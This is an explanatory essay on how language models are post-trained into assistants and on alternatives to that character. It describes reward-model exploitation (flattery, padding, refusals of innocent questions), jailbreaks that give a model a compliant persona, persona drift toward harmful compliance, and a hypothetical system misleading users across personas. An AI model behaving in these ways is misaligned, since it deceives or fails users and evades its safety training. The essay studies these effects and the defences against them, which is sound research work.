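# Alternatives to training language models as assistants

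## How a text predictor is turned into an assistant

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Most people encounter one as a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, a helpful character that answers questions and carries out tasks for one user at a time. Training produces that character, and developers could train the model for something else. Researchers have proposed several alternatives: leaving the model as a pure text predictor, training it to extend its user's own work, training it to judge which statements are true, training it to write as ordinary people do, and training several models together. Each proposal changes part of the usual method, which first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text and then trains it on conversations and tasks.

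### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions* appendix writes as

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

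Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training makes real text more probable under the model by reducing the loss, which is the sum of $-\log P_\theta$ over every token in the text. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

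In *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that models are usually trained to predict text on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more from the web, books, code and other documents. A model with only this training is called a base model. All training after this is called post-training.

A base model continues documents, and a good continuation of a question is not always an answer. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if the text were a quiz sheet. Lambert gives a similar example, using an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

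### Why predicting text means modelling people

People wrote most of the training text, and what a person writes next depends on what that person believes and wants. A predictor will therefore do better if it can infer what sort of author wrote the text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this in a toy world with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and is not labeled with the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long, and trained a small neural network to predict them.

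The network learned the author types anyway. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear readout of the network's internal state halfway through an article recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. The state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. But the network's output as a whole gave no consistent account of the toy world, since each article might contradict the one before.

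Andreas designed that world so that identifying the author would be useful, and real beliefs don't come as lists of propositions. Product reviews are a more natural case. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One neuron came to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

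Larger models do this with several characters at once. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. The model continued the story with David's dilemma and a lukewarm reference, which required keeping track of what each character knew and wanted. A persona is a character, real or fictional, whose words and traits a model can reproduce.

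### The conversation as a document

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers start by giving it a conversation to continue, written as a script. Each passage has a role: "system" for background instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the replies. Special marker tokens open and close each passage. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that when the model is used, the script ends with the marker that opens an assistant passage. The model continues from there until it produces the closing marker, and the user sees the result as a reply.

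The Assistant is the persona whose turns the model writes in such a script. It is distinct from the model, which could also write the user's turns, or a story about David and Linda.

In 2021, a script of sample conversations was nearly enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, placed fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each new request to a base model. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written them ad hoc, and none showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The base model still took on the assistant's character and often avoided harmful behaviour that the conversations didn't cover.

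A prompt like this changes only the text the model is continuing, not its parameters. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt will predict 64 next, while a model trained on the list won't predict 64 without relevant context, though it will recognize the counting pattern sooner. The researchers also built the prompt's effect into the parameters by training a copy of the model to give, without the prompt, the probabilities that the original gave with it. They called this context distillation. Contractors slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one, choosing it in about 53% of comparisons.

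Askell and colleagues expected that prompting would eventually not be enough. A model that imitates honest-seeming text may produce text implying that it can book a flight when it can't, because the people in its training text could. Developers therefore went on to change the model's parameters with assistant training, which is post-training that rewards good Assistant turns in conversations with a user.

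### Imitating chosen answers

The first step is imitation, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect conversations with good answers and continue ordinary next-token training on them, with one alteration. The loss counts only the Assistant's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in A} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $A$ is the set of positions that hold the Assistant's words. The user's words still stand to the right of the bar, so the model reads them, but it gets no credit for predicting them. Programmers call this masking. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, sums up the effect as learning how to respond and not how to ask. Leaving the mask out is a common slip. *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, a post of advice for alignment researchers, calls it by far the most common mistake its author sees, one that turns up in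 almost every project the author supervises.

The model's behaviour changes quickly. The RLHF Book suggests an exercise in which a base model of about one billion parameters is trained on a small set of conversations. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers and then stops.

### Rewarding better answers

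Imitation needs someone to write a good answer, and judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT on that difference. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the imitation step. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, from best to worst. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. For each pair of answers, with $y_w$ the preferred one and $y_l$ the other, the loss is

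$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score of zero has no special meaning. The scores also reflect the raters' disagreements. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers.

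Written principles can replace some of the raters' work. Lambert, in *Lecture 13*, traces this approach to Anthropic's Constitutional AI of December 2022, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of plain-language principles and also generates the preference data. Anthropic later used a variant to train character. Researchers write down a trait, and the model writes questions related to it, answers them and ranks the answers by how well they express the trait. By January 2026 Anthropic's list had grown into a long prose document about who Claude should be. According to Lambert, OpenAI's Model Spec instead describes the behaviour that training should produce, so that outsiders can tell a deliberate refusal from a fault. The companies have not made public how hard they work to make their models follow these documents.

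### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

In the last step the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. In its standard form this step maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and the first term is its average reward. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning, which for InstructGPT was the imitation-trained model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from that copy. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers that $\pi$ gives. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized.

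The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained hard enough to score well on it will exploit its errors. The familiar symptoms, according to Lambert, are padded answers, flattery, and refusals of innocent questions such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer.

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert derives what the penalised objective would produce if training reached its optimum. Each answer's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives a curt answer 80% of the time and a helpful one 20% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. The helpful answer rises to about 40% at $\beta = 1$ and about 93% at $\beta = 0.25$. An answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero whatever its reward, so in this idealised form reinforcement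 learning only reweights answers that the reference model could already give.

Many current recipes drop the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes removing it from the training on reasoning problems to speed up improvement, and Lambert notes that the recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, also omit it. Tests of correctness, such as whether a program runs, are harder to exploit than a reward model, so the penalty is less needed. Reinforcement learning also seems to keep the model near its starting point without the penalty. Lambert cites work in which, among the many ways of solving a new task, it tended to settle on those closest to the original model.

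The methods of post-training have changed more than its goal. *GLM-5* describes the goal as turning the base model into a "highly capable assistant". Training begins with imitation, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code, and then on software and search tasks. A general stage then rewards correctness, "emotional intelligence" and the quality of particular kinds of work, with scores from fixed rules, reward models and language models acting as judges. The developers also add answers by human experts as examples of style, because training only on machine-written answers tends to produce wordy and formulaic prose.

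### One transcript, three training targets

With only a small change, the same data can produce something other than an assistant, as a short conversation illustrates. A user writes that a loaf came out flat and asks why. The Assistant blames old yeast, the user objects that the yeast was new, and the Assistant suggests a longer rise. The conversation has 21 tokens if we count each word as one token and leave out the markers.

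| Training target | "My bread came out flat. Why?" | "Your yeast may be old." | "It was new." | "Then the dough needed longer to rise." | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | context | trained | context | trained | 12 |
| User model | trained | context | trained | context | 9 |
| Plain predictor | trained | trained | trained | trained | 21 |

All three rows use the same formula and differ only in which positions are counted. Some developers count only the Assistant's final turn, which would leave seven tokens in the first row. The second row follows *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which used real chat logs to train models that write the human side of a conversation, called user models. The paper also gave these models a one-line summary of what the user wanted and a special token for ending the conversation when it was finished.

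### What the alternatives change

A developer can therefore change whose words the model learns to write by changing a line of code. Some alternatives also need a different kind of training document. An amplifier is a model trained to predict what its user would have produced with more time or resources, so its training text is the user's own work, which may contain no replies.

Developers decide separately what to reward. Assistant training favours answers that raters or judges approve of, or that pass tests. A truth predictor, a model trained to output the probability that a statement is true, would be rewarded for how accurate that probability was, even if it was unwelcome.

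Developers also choose how many agents take part in an episode, which is one run of reinforcement learning from the opening prompt to the final reward. Each InstructGPT episode consisted of one customer's prompt, one answer and one score. Episodes for software and search tasks are much longer but don't require a second agent. In multi-agent training, several agents take part in the same episode and at least one learns from the outcome, which raises the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to the shared result.

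A base model has no default character. It writes like a forum poster, a novelist or a physics textbook, depending on the text it is given. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as teaching the model to play one particular character. Marks and colleagues think that post-training selects and refines a persona the model had already learned from text.

These decisions are largely independent. A team of agents trained together may consist entirely of Assistants, and a user model may have a very stable character. If an experiment changes two of these decisions at once, researchers can't tell which one made the difference. Similarly, an argument against giving a model a stable character is not a reason to train agents in groups.

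The evidence on the alternatives is correspondingly a mix of conceptual arguments, formal theory, measurements of trained models, controlled experiments, observations of running systems and companies' reports on their own products. A theorem about an ideal predictor applies to real models only to the extent that their training meets the theorem's assumptions. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a training target, but they often use small models and short tasks. A company's report may describe a full-scale system, but the company also sells that system.

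## Why developers train assistants

A developer with a base model could train it towards any of the targets described above, but most choose the Assistant. The usual explanations are what customers ask for, what data developers have, and how readily a text predictor learns to play a helpful character. Researchers have measured customers' requests on a large scale. The other two explanations rest mostly on argument, though experiments support some of their steps. A rival account holds that commercial incentives and the culture of computer science shape the choice more than technical reasons do.

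### What people ask for

People usually bring a chatbot a request, but a base model, which predicts text, may continue the request instead of fulfilling it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that set up a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 is a finished assistant model, but without those markers its output looks much like a base model's. It treated the request as text in a Jupyter notebook, a file of code and notes, and produced the notebook's closing lines. To get a poem from a base model, a user has to write the start of a document in which a poem is likely to come next.

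In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues measured how much assistant training helped. Contractors compared answers from InstructGPT with answers from GPT-3, its base model, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer about 85% of the time. They still preferred it about 71% of the time when the researchers added examples of instruction-following before GPT-3's prompts. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

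The fall from 85% to 71% suggests that part of GPT-3's disadvantage was a matter of format, which a better prompt could fix, while the rest took training. Both models are long obsolete, but OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* is the largest published record of what people do with ChatGPT. It covers messages sent from individual accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. A language model sorts a sample of one million messages a month from adult users, and OpenAI adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers all 24 spreadsheets in the release.

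| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing and editing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, mathematics, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related messages, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five is for looking things up, roughly the same share as for writing. Looking things up and seeking practical guidance together account for nearly half of all messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it.

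These figures understate business use. As Rijo notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), OpenAI leaves out its business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, so some of the fall in technical help may only mean programmers have moved to other tools. By contrast, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026. By purpose, 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were coursework.

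Outside researchers can't reanalyse the companies' data, so some have collected their own. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults agreed to share between July 2025 and June 2026. Health and medicine was the most common of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations. Users asked a question in four out of five of those conversations, and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%.

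Not every message is a request, however. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country. Over three years, conversations in which people mainly expressed views or feelings grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more, while the share in which they handed over a task did not grow. The participants do paid piecework online and two thirds are men, so they don't represent their countries' populations. Still, someone who vents about a bad day wants a listener more than a completed task. A listener is also a conversational character, but a developer might train it differently from one that completes tasks.

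All of these studies observe people who had already chosen an assistant. People who wanted a novel continued in its own style, or a bare probability for a forecast, had less reason to be in the sample. OpenAI counts more than a billion ChatGPT users, which shows that assistants are popular but doesn't show that people would have rejected something else. The InstructGPT result compares an assistant with a base model that had no further training, rather than with a model trained equally carefully for a different purpose.

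Users' requests are also an imperfect guide to what would help them. In the Rutgers panel, users asked ChatGPT for evidence in 0.22% of political conversations. A developer who relied on requests alone would see almost no demand for a truth predictor, even if many of those users would benefit from one.

### What the data make easy

Human writing contains many examples of people explaining things patiently, so a base model has plenty of material for a helpful character before post-training begins. The post-training data also favor such a character. According to Marks and colleagues, essentially all post-training episodes for AI assistants are dialogues between a user and an Assistant. Researchers outside the companies can use public collections of similar dialogues, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which each contain roughly a million conversations according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella.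 A company with a popular chatbot has far more. OpenAI's usage statistics exclude users who opted out of having their conversations used for training, which implies that the company may train on the rest.

Developers can also use chat logs to train models other than assistants. Naous and colleagues trained their user models on the same kind of logs. Ratings are harder to repurpose, because contractors who rank answers and users who click a thumbs-down are judging the Assistant's turn. A developer who wanted to reward realistic user turns, or good continuations of a novelist's draft, would have to collect new judgements.

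Earlier assistants also influence the text that later base models learn from, because people post their conversations with chatbots, and journalists and researchers write about how chatbots behave. Marks and colleagues argue that each generation of chatbots thus helps build a concept of an AI assistant that the next generation can use. As experimental support for part of this argument, they cite work by Tice and others, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the training text shifted the finished assistant's behavior in the same direction.

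Old chatbot transcripts could make each assistant easier to train than the last, as the formula for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty shows. In the earlier example, training with $\beta = 1$ raised the probability of the helpful answer from 20% to about 40%. If old transcripts had already raised the starting probability to 50%, the same training would bring it to about 73%.

Training assistants makes later assistants easier to train. An assistant attracts users, the users produce logs and ratings in the assistant format, and the public transcripts make the next base model a better starting point for another assistant. A developer training something other than an assistant gets little of this help. Recent web text could even make the work harder, if base models trained on it tend to write like a chatbot where the document calls for something else.

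It is unclear how strong the loop is. Marks and colleagues argue for it from examples and don't estimate how much assistant text the training data contain. Researchers could test it by comparing base models of similar size trained on text from before and after ChatGPT's release. If the loop matters, the later models should need less post-training to become assistants.

### Why a character is easy to learn

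Even a developer with ideal data for training something other than an assistant would have to deal with what a base model has already learned. Marks and colleagues address this in the persona selection model, a theory with two parts. First, a network that learns to predict text learns to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Second, post-training refines the network's model of one persona, the Assistant, and people who use an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that persona. Someone who understood the Assistant's traits could therefore predict much of what the product will do. They credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Andreas.

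On this theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Written as Bayes' rule, the update is

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

where $c$ is a candidate character, $x$ is the user's message and $y$ is the answer that training rewards. Suppose there are only two candidates, a patient expert with a starting probability of 10% and a sarcastic forum poster with 90%. The expert would give a certain careful answer half the time and the poster would give it one time in twenty. One such example raises the expert's probability to about 53%, and a second raises it to about 92%. Marks and colleagues think that the strict version of this picture, in which post-training does nothing except reweight characters, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

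Goal-directed behaviour can arise with no human character behind it. Networks that began with random parameters have learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate. It therefore isn't obvious that training a language model should work by reusing personas, but Marks and colleagues offer two main reasons to expect that it does.

Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. A base model can write good code but often writes mediocre code, because much of the code in its training text is mediocre and good code is not always the most likely continuation. On this view, post-training makes good code more likely without teaching the model much that is new. The less a model learns in post-training, the more its behaviour should come from the personas it started with.

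The evidence on whether post-training can teach a model new abilities is mixed, and Marks and colleagues call the question very poorly understood. They cite a study by Guo and others in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training adds few entirely new abilities. They also cite a study by Donoway and others in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

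The other reason Marks and colleagues give is that a persona is a simple way to fit the training examples. A base model has learned to imitate people with many different goals in many situations, so it can produce a new character by combining beliefs, aims and habits it already represents. The examples also suit such a character, because training rewards the model for conversing as a helpful, knowledgeable and ethical person would, and never for text that decodes into robot arm movements. Finally, training probably favours reusing existing mechanisms over building duplicates. Marks and colleagues compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

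The evolutionary comparison is only an analogy, and the idea that deep learning tends toward reuse is a conjecture. Experiments on trained models provide more direct evidence by checking whether assistant training changes the internal patterns a base model uses to represent characters.

If the theory is right, it explains why assistants turn out human-like without anyone aiming for it. In Anthropic's summary of the work, Marks and colleagues write, "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". But the theory explains less well why developers train assistants at all. Its argument from simplicity starts from training examples that are conversations with a helpful character, and developers chose those examples. Reuse should also help with other human characters, such as the people a user model imitates or the historian whose manuscript an amplifier continues. On this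 theory, the Assistant is no easier to learn than the historian, though any human character is easier to learn than a truth predictor, which has to give a probability that no particular person in the training text would have given.

The advantage may also shrink. Marks and two colleagues expect the argument about existing abilities to weaken as developers scale up post-training, because longer training gives a network more opportunity to learn behaviour from scratch. They are less sure about the argument from simplicity, which could fail if developers trained models for work that no human does, such as interpreting genomic data or industrial sensors directly, or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. On the other hand, text about earlier chatbots gives later models a ready-made AI character to build on. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did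 not find that the theory predicted behaviour less well afterwards, though they describe this as an intuition rather than a measurement.

They also describe how training could produce behaviour that belongs to no single persona. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a whole still misleads the user in a way that a developer who studied only the characters would miss.

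### Incentives and research culture

Technical explanations can make a commercial decision look inevitable. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, the economist Unger and the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) object to what they see as technological determinism in Silicon Valley, the belief that AI has an internal logic that favours replacing human labour. They argue that AI can develop in several directions, including tools that make teams of people and models more capable. They think research leans towards automation partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the intellectual culture of computer science.

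Unger and Narayanan are writing about automation, which is a different choice from giving a model an assistant's character. An Assistant can help a doctor think through a diagnosis, and a system that automates factory scheduling needs no character. Their argument applies here because assistant training often judges a system by its final output, which is the feature they criticise most. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, ranked finished answers. Unger and Narayanan would prefer agents that reveal their sources, assumptions and uncertainties as they work, so that people can step in. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents produce working programs that no engineer can read. They expect that engineers would find such agents dystopian, because the agents would replace them without adding to their abilities.

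This account overlaps with the one from demand, since demand is also an economic incentive, but the two differ over whose demand counts. Most messages from individual ChatGPT users are unrelated to work, and the largest category is practical guidance. That gives developers a reason to build a good conversational adviser and little reason to automate jobs. If developers still put much of their effort into agents that finish long software tasks alone, they are following business customers or their own ambitions. The usage studies can't show which, because OpenAI's data on individual users exclude business customers.

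Unger and Narayanan concede that suitable training data is scarce. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, with no record of the sketches and revisions behind them, can at best produce another painting. It can't take anyone through the steps. Software is unusual because public code repositories record each change, while law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable. An amplifier would face the same shortage, because a model would need to learn from drafts as well as finished briefs to predict what a lawyer would have written with another week.

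But this shortage is partly a result of what companies have chosen to pay for. Unger and Narayanan describe a "quiet gold rush" to record how people work, by specialist firms such as Mercor and by Meta, which has been studying its own employees. Much of this data goes towards automation, though the same records could train more collaborative systems. This is the best evidence for their view, because it shows that companies collect missing data when they see a return.

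Commercial incentives explain less about how easily a model learns to be an assistant. A company that changed its commercial goals would still start from a base model that can imitate many human characters. Incentives can explain which conversations and rewards developers use in training, while the persona selection model concerns what a network learns from them. If a company found a large market for a non-assistant model, the two accounts would predict different results. If incentives are what matter, competitors should copy the product quickly and with little technical trouble. If ease of learning matters more, their models should keep drifting back towards a helpful character.

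## Measurements of what assistant training changes

If post-training selects a character that the base model could already play, traces of the other characters should survive in the finished assistant. Researchers have looked for these traces inside the networks and in what the models write when it isn't the Assistant's turn. Most of these experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial models. These open models are smaller and older than the assistants most people now use.

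### The Assistant Axis

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and check whether the point moves in a consistent direction when the model changes character. Lu and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and hive, with five prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A second language model judged which answers fitted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers.

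Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The leading direction had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The ordering was similar in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two. When the models answered as themselves, their activations fell 3% of the way in from the professional end of the range. The Assistant was much nearer the middle on the next nine directions. They therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for the other roles.

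The Assistant's extreme position depends partly on which characters it is compared with. A list with many ghosts and prophets will make the contrast between fantastical and professional characters look important. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared the task preferences of the Assistant and six personas, and found the Assistant near the centre. The paper also trained simple readouts of one persona's preferences and applied them to another persona. The readouts' errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona they were trained on, and not especially towards the Assistant's.

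Lu and colleagues ran two tests of whether the axis exists before post-training. They fed Gemma's base model answers written by the tuned model and found nearly the same leading directions as in the tuned model. They also steered two base models by adding the axis from tuned models to their activations while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The base models then wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious purpose. A base model can evidently represent the distinction, but the answers in one test and the axis in the other came from tuned models, so neither test shows that a base model's own writing would vary mainly along this axis.

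Steering the tuned models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt other personas. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and developer. With steering, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering the models towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks assigned the model a character likely to comply. Without steering, they produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without an assigned character. The reduction came mostly from the steered models turning their replies to something harmless.

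A developer who dropped the Assistant character might therefore lose much of the model's caution. But the caution may be tied to that character only because safety training was done on the Assistant's turns. These measurements can't show whether a different character, trained with the same care, would be just as safe.

### Persona drift

A model can also leave its usual character without anyone asking it to, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This pattern appeared in all three models and with all three simulated users.

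The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position, so "drift" was not simply a slow slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved since the last one. Ordinary requests could also bring the Assistant back. In one conversation, a jailbreak led Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading. After several requests for plain explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused about half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport.

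Replies far from the Assistant end were more often followed by harmful ones, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models, so distance explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The particular character also matters, since an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied with more harmful requests.

To limit drift, the researchers set a floor on the model's position along the axis. They call the method activation capping:

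$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position along it and $\tau$ is the floor. Suppose $v$ has length one and the floor is 5. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and raises the position to 5. If the position is 8, the minimum is 0 and $h$ stays the same.

Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering their scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Even at 60%, more than a quarter of the jailbreaks would still succeed. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the trade-off would probably look worse on new ones. In a simulated conversation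 with a suicidal user, the uncapped Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress.

None of the four tests measured fiction writing, although requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved the models away from the Assistant. Capping prevents this movement, which a novelist might want.

### Role-play and stories

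A user who doesn't want the Assistant can ask the model to be someone else. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the Assistant remains when the model does. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea or habit. Gemma 3 4B replied to emotional messages as itself and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy. It also wrote stories that had their own characters.

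The role-played characters kept many of the Assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every speaker, including a dog. Another, which makes the model describe itself as artificial, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character. In the network's middle layers, ordinary replies shared 44 of the selected features with role-play but only seven with stories. In the middle and later layers, the selected features that induce Assistant traits were almost absent from stories.

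A model told to play a novelist is still partly an assistant playing a novelist, and asking it for a story moves it further from its usual character. Part of the difference may come from the task, because a story has no user to comfort or offer help to, so there is little use for those features.

Danilov and colleagues also found two features that distinguish immersed writing from the Assistant's detached manner. One was active in 7.7% of ordinary samples and the other in 4.3%, but both were active in every sample where the user asked for a story. When the researchers suppressed them, Gemma tended to write like an assistant trying to portray a character. The second feature also became active unprompted in 23% of replies to users who expressed stress, which the researchers connect to persona drift. Gemma changed immediately in emotional conversations, while Llama 3.1 8B changed over several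 turns.

### What activations cannot prove

A pattern of activations can track something without affecting what the model writes. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin and Lindsey (2026) found one pattern that tracked how uncertain a model was about its next token and another that tracked how surprising the last token had been. Both were easy to read from the activations, so the researchers had to intervene on them to find out how their effects differed. Steering along the uncertainty pattern barely changed the model's uncertainty, while changing the surprise pattern did.

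Interventions can mislead as well, because a hard push in almost any direction changes the output. Danilov and colleagues pushed Gemma along 50 random directions at each of three layers, and between 40% and 72% of them had effects consistent enough to pass the test for real features. No random direction induced Assistant traits, which supports the researchers' labels, but few real features did either, at most about 7% in any layer. Deleting a feature can hide its contribution to a behaviour, because a network often carries the same information in several places and the behaviour may survive the deletion.

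These methods also depend on what people choose to look for. Lu and colleagues think a single straight direction probably doesn't capture the Assistant. In ordinary chats, the directions that separate their roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar, but it could also include a tendency unrelated to any of the 275 roles. An axis that predicts harmful answers is therefore useful for monitoring a model, but it doesn't show whether the model has goals of its own.

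### When someone else is speaking

Researchers can also look for such goals by having a tuned model write text that isn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that stops just before the result of a coin flip. The user says that on heads they will ask for the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and on tails for a script to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the tuned model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

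The Assistant's preferences affected the model's prediction of what the user would say about the coin flip, even though poison has no bearing on how a coin lands. Assistant training normally scores only the Assistant's tokens, so it doesn't directly teach the model what users write.

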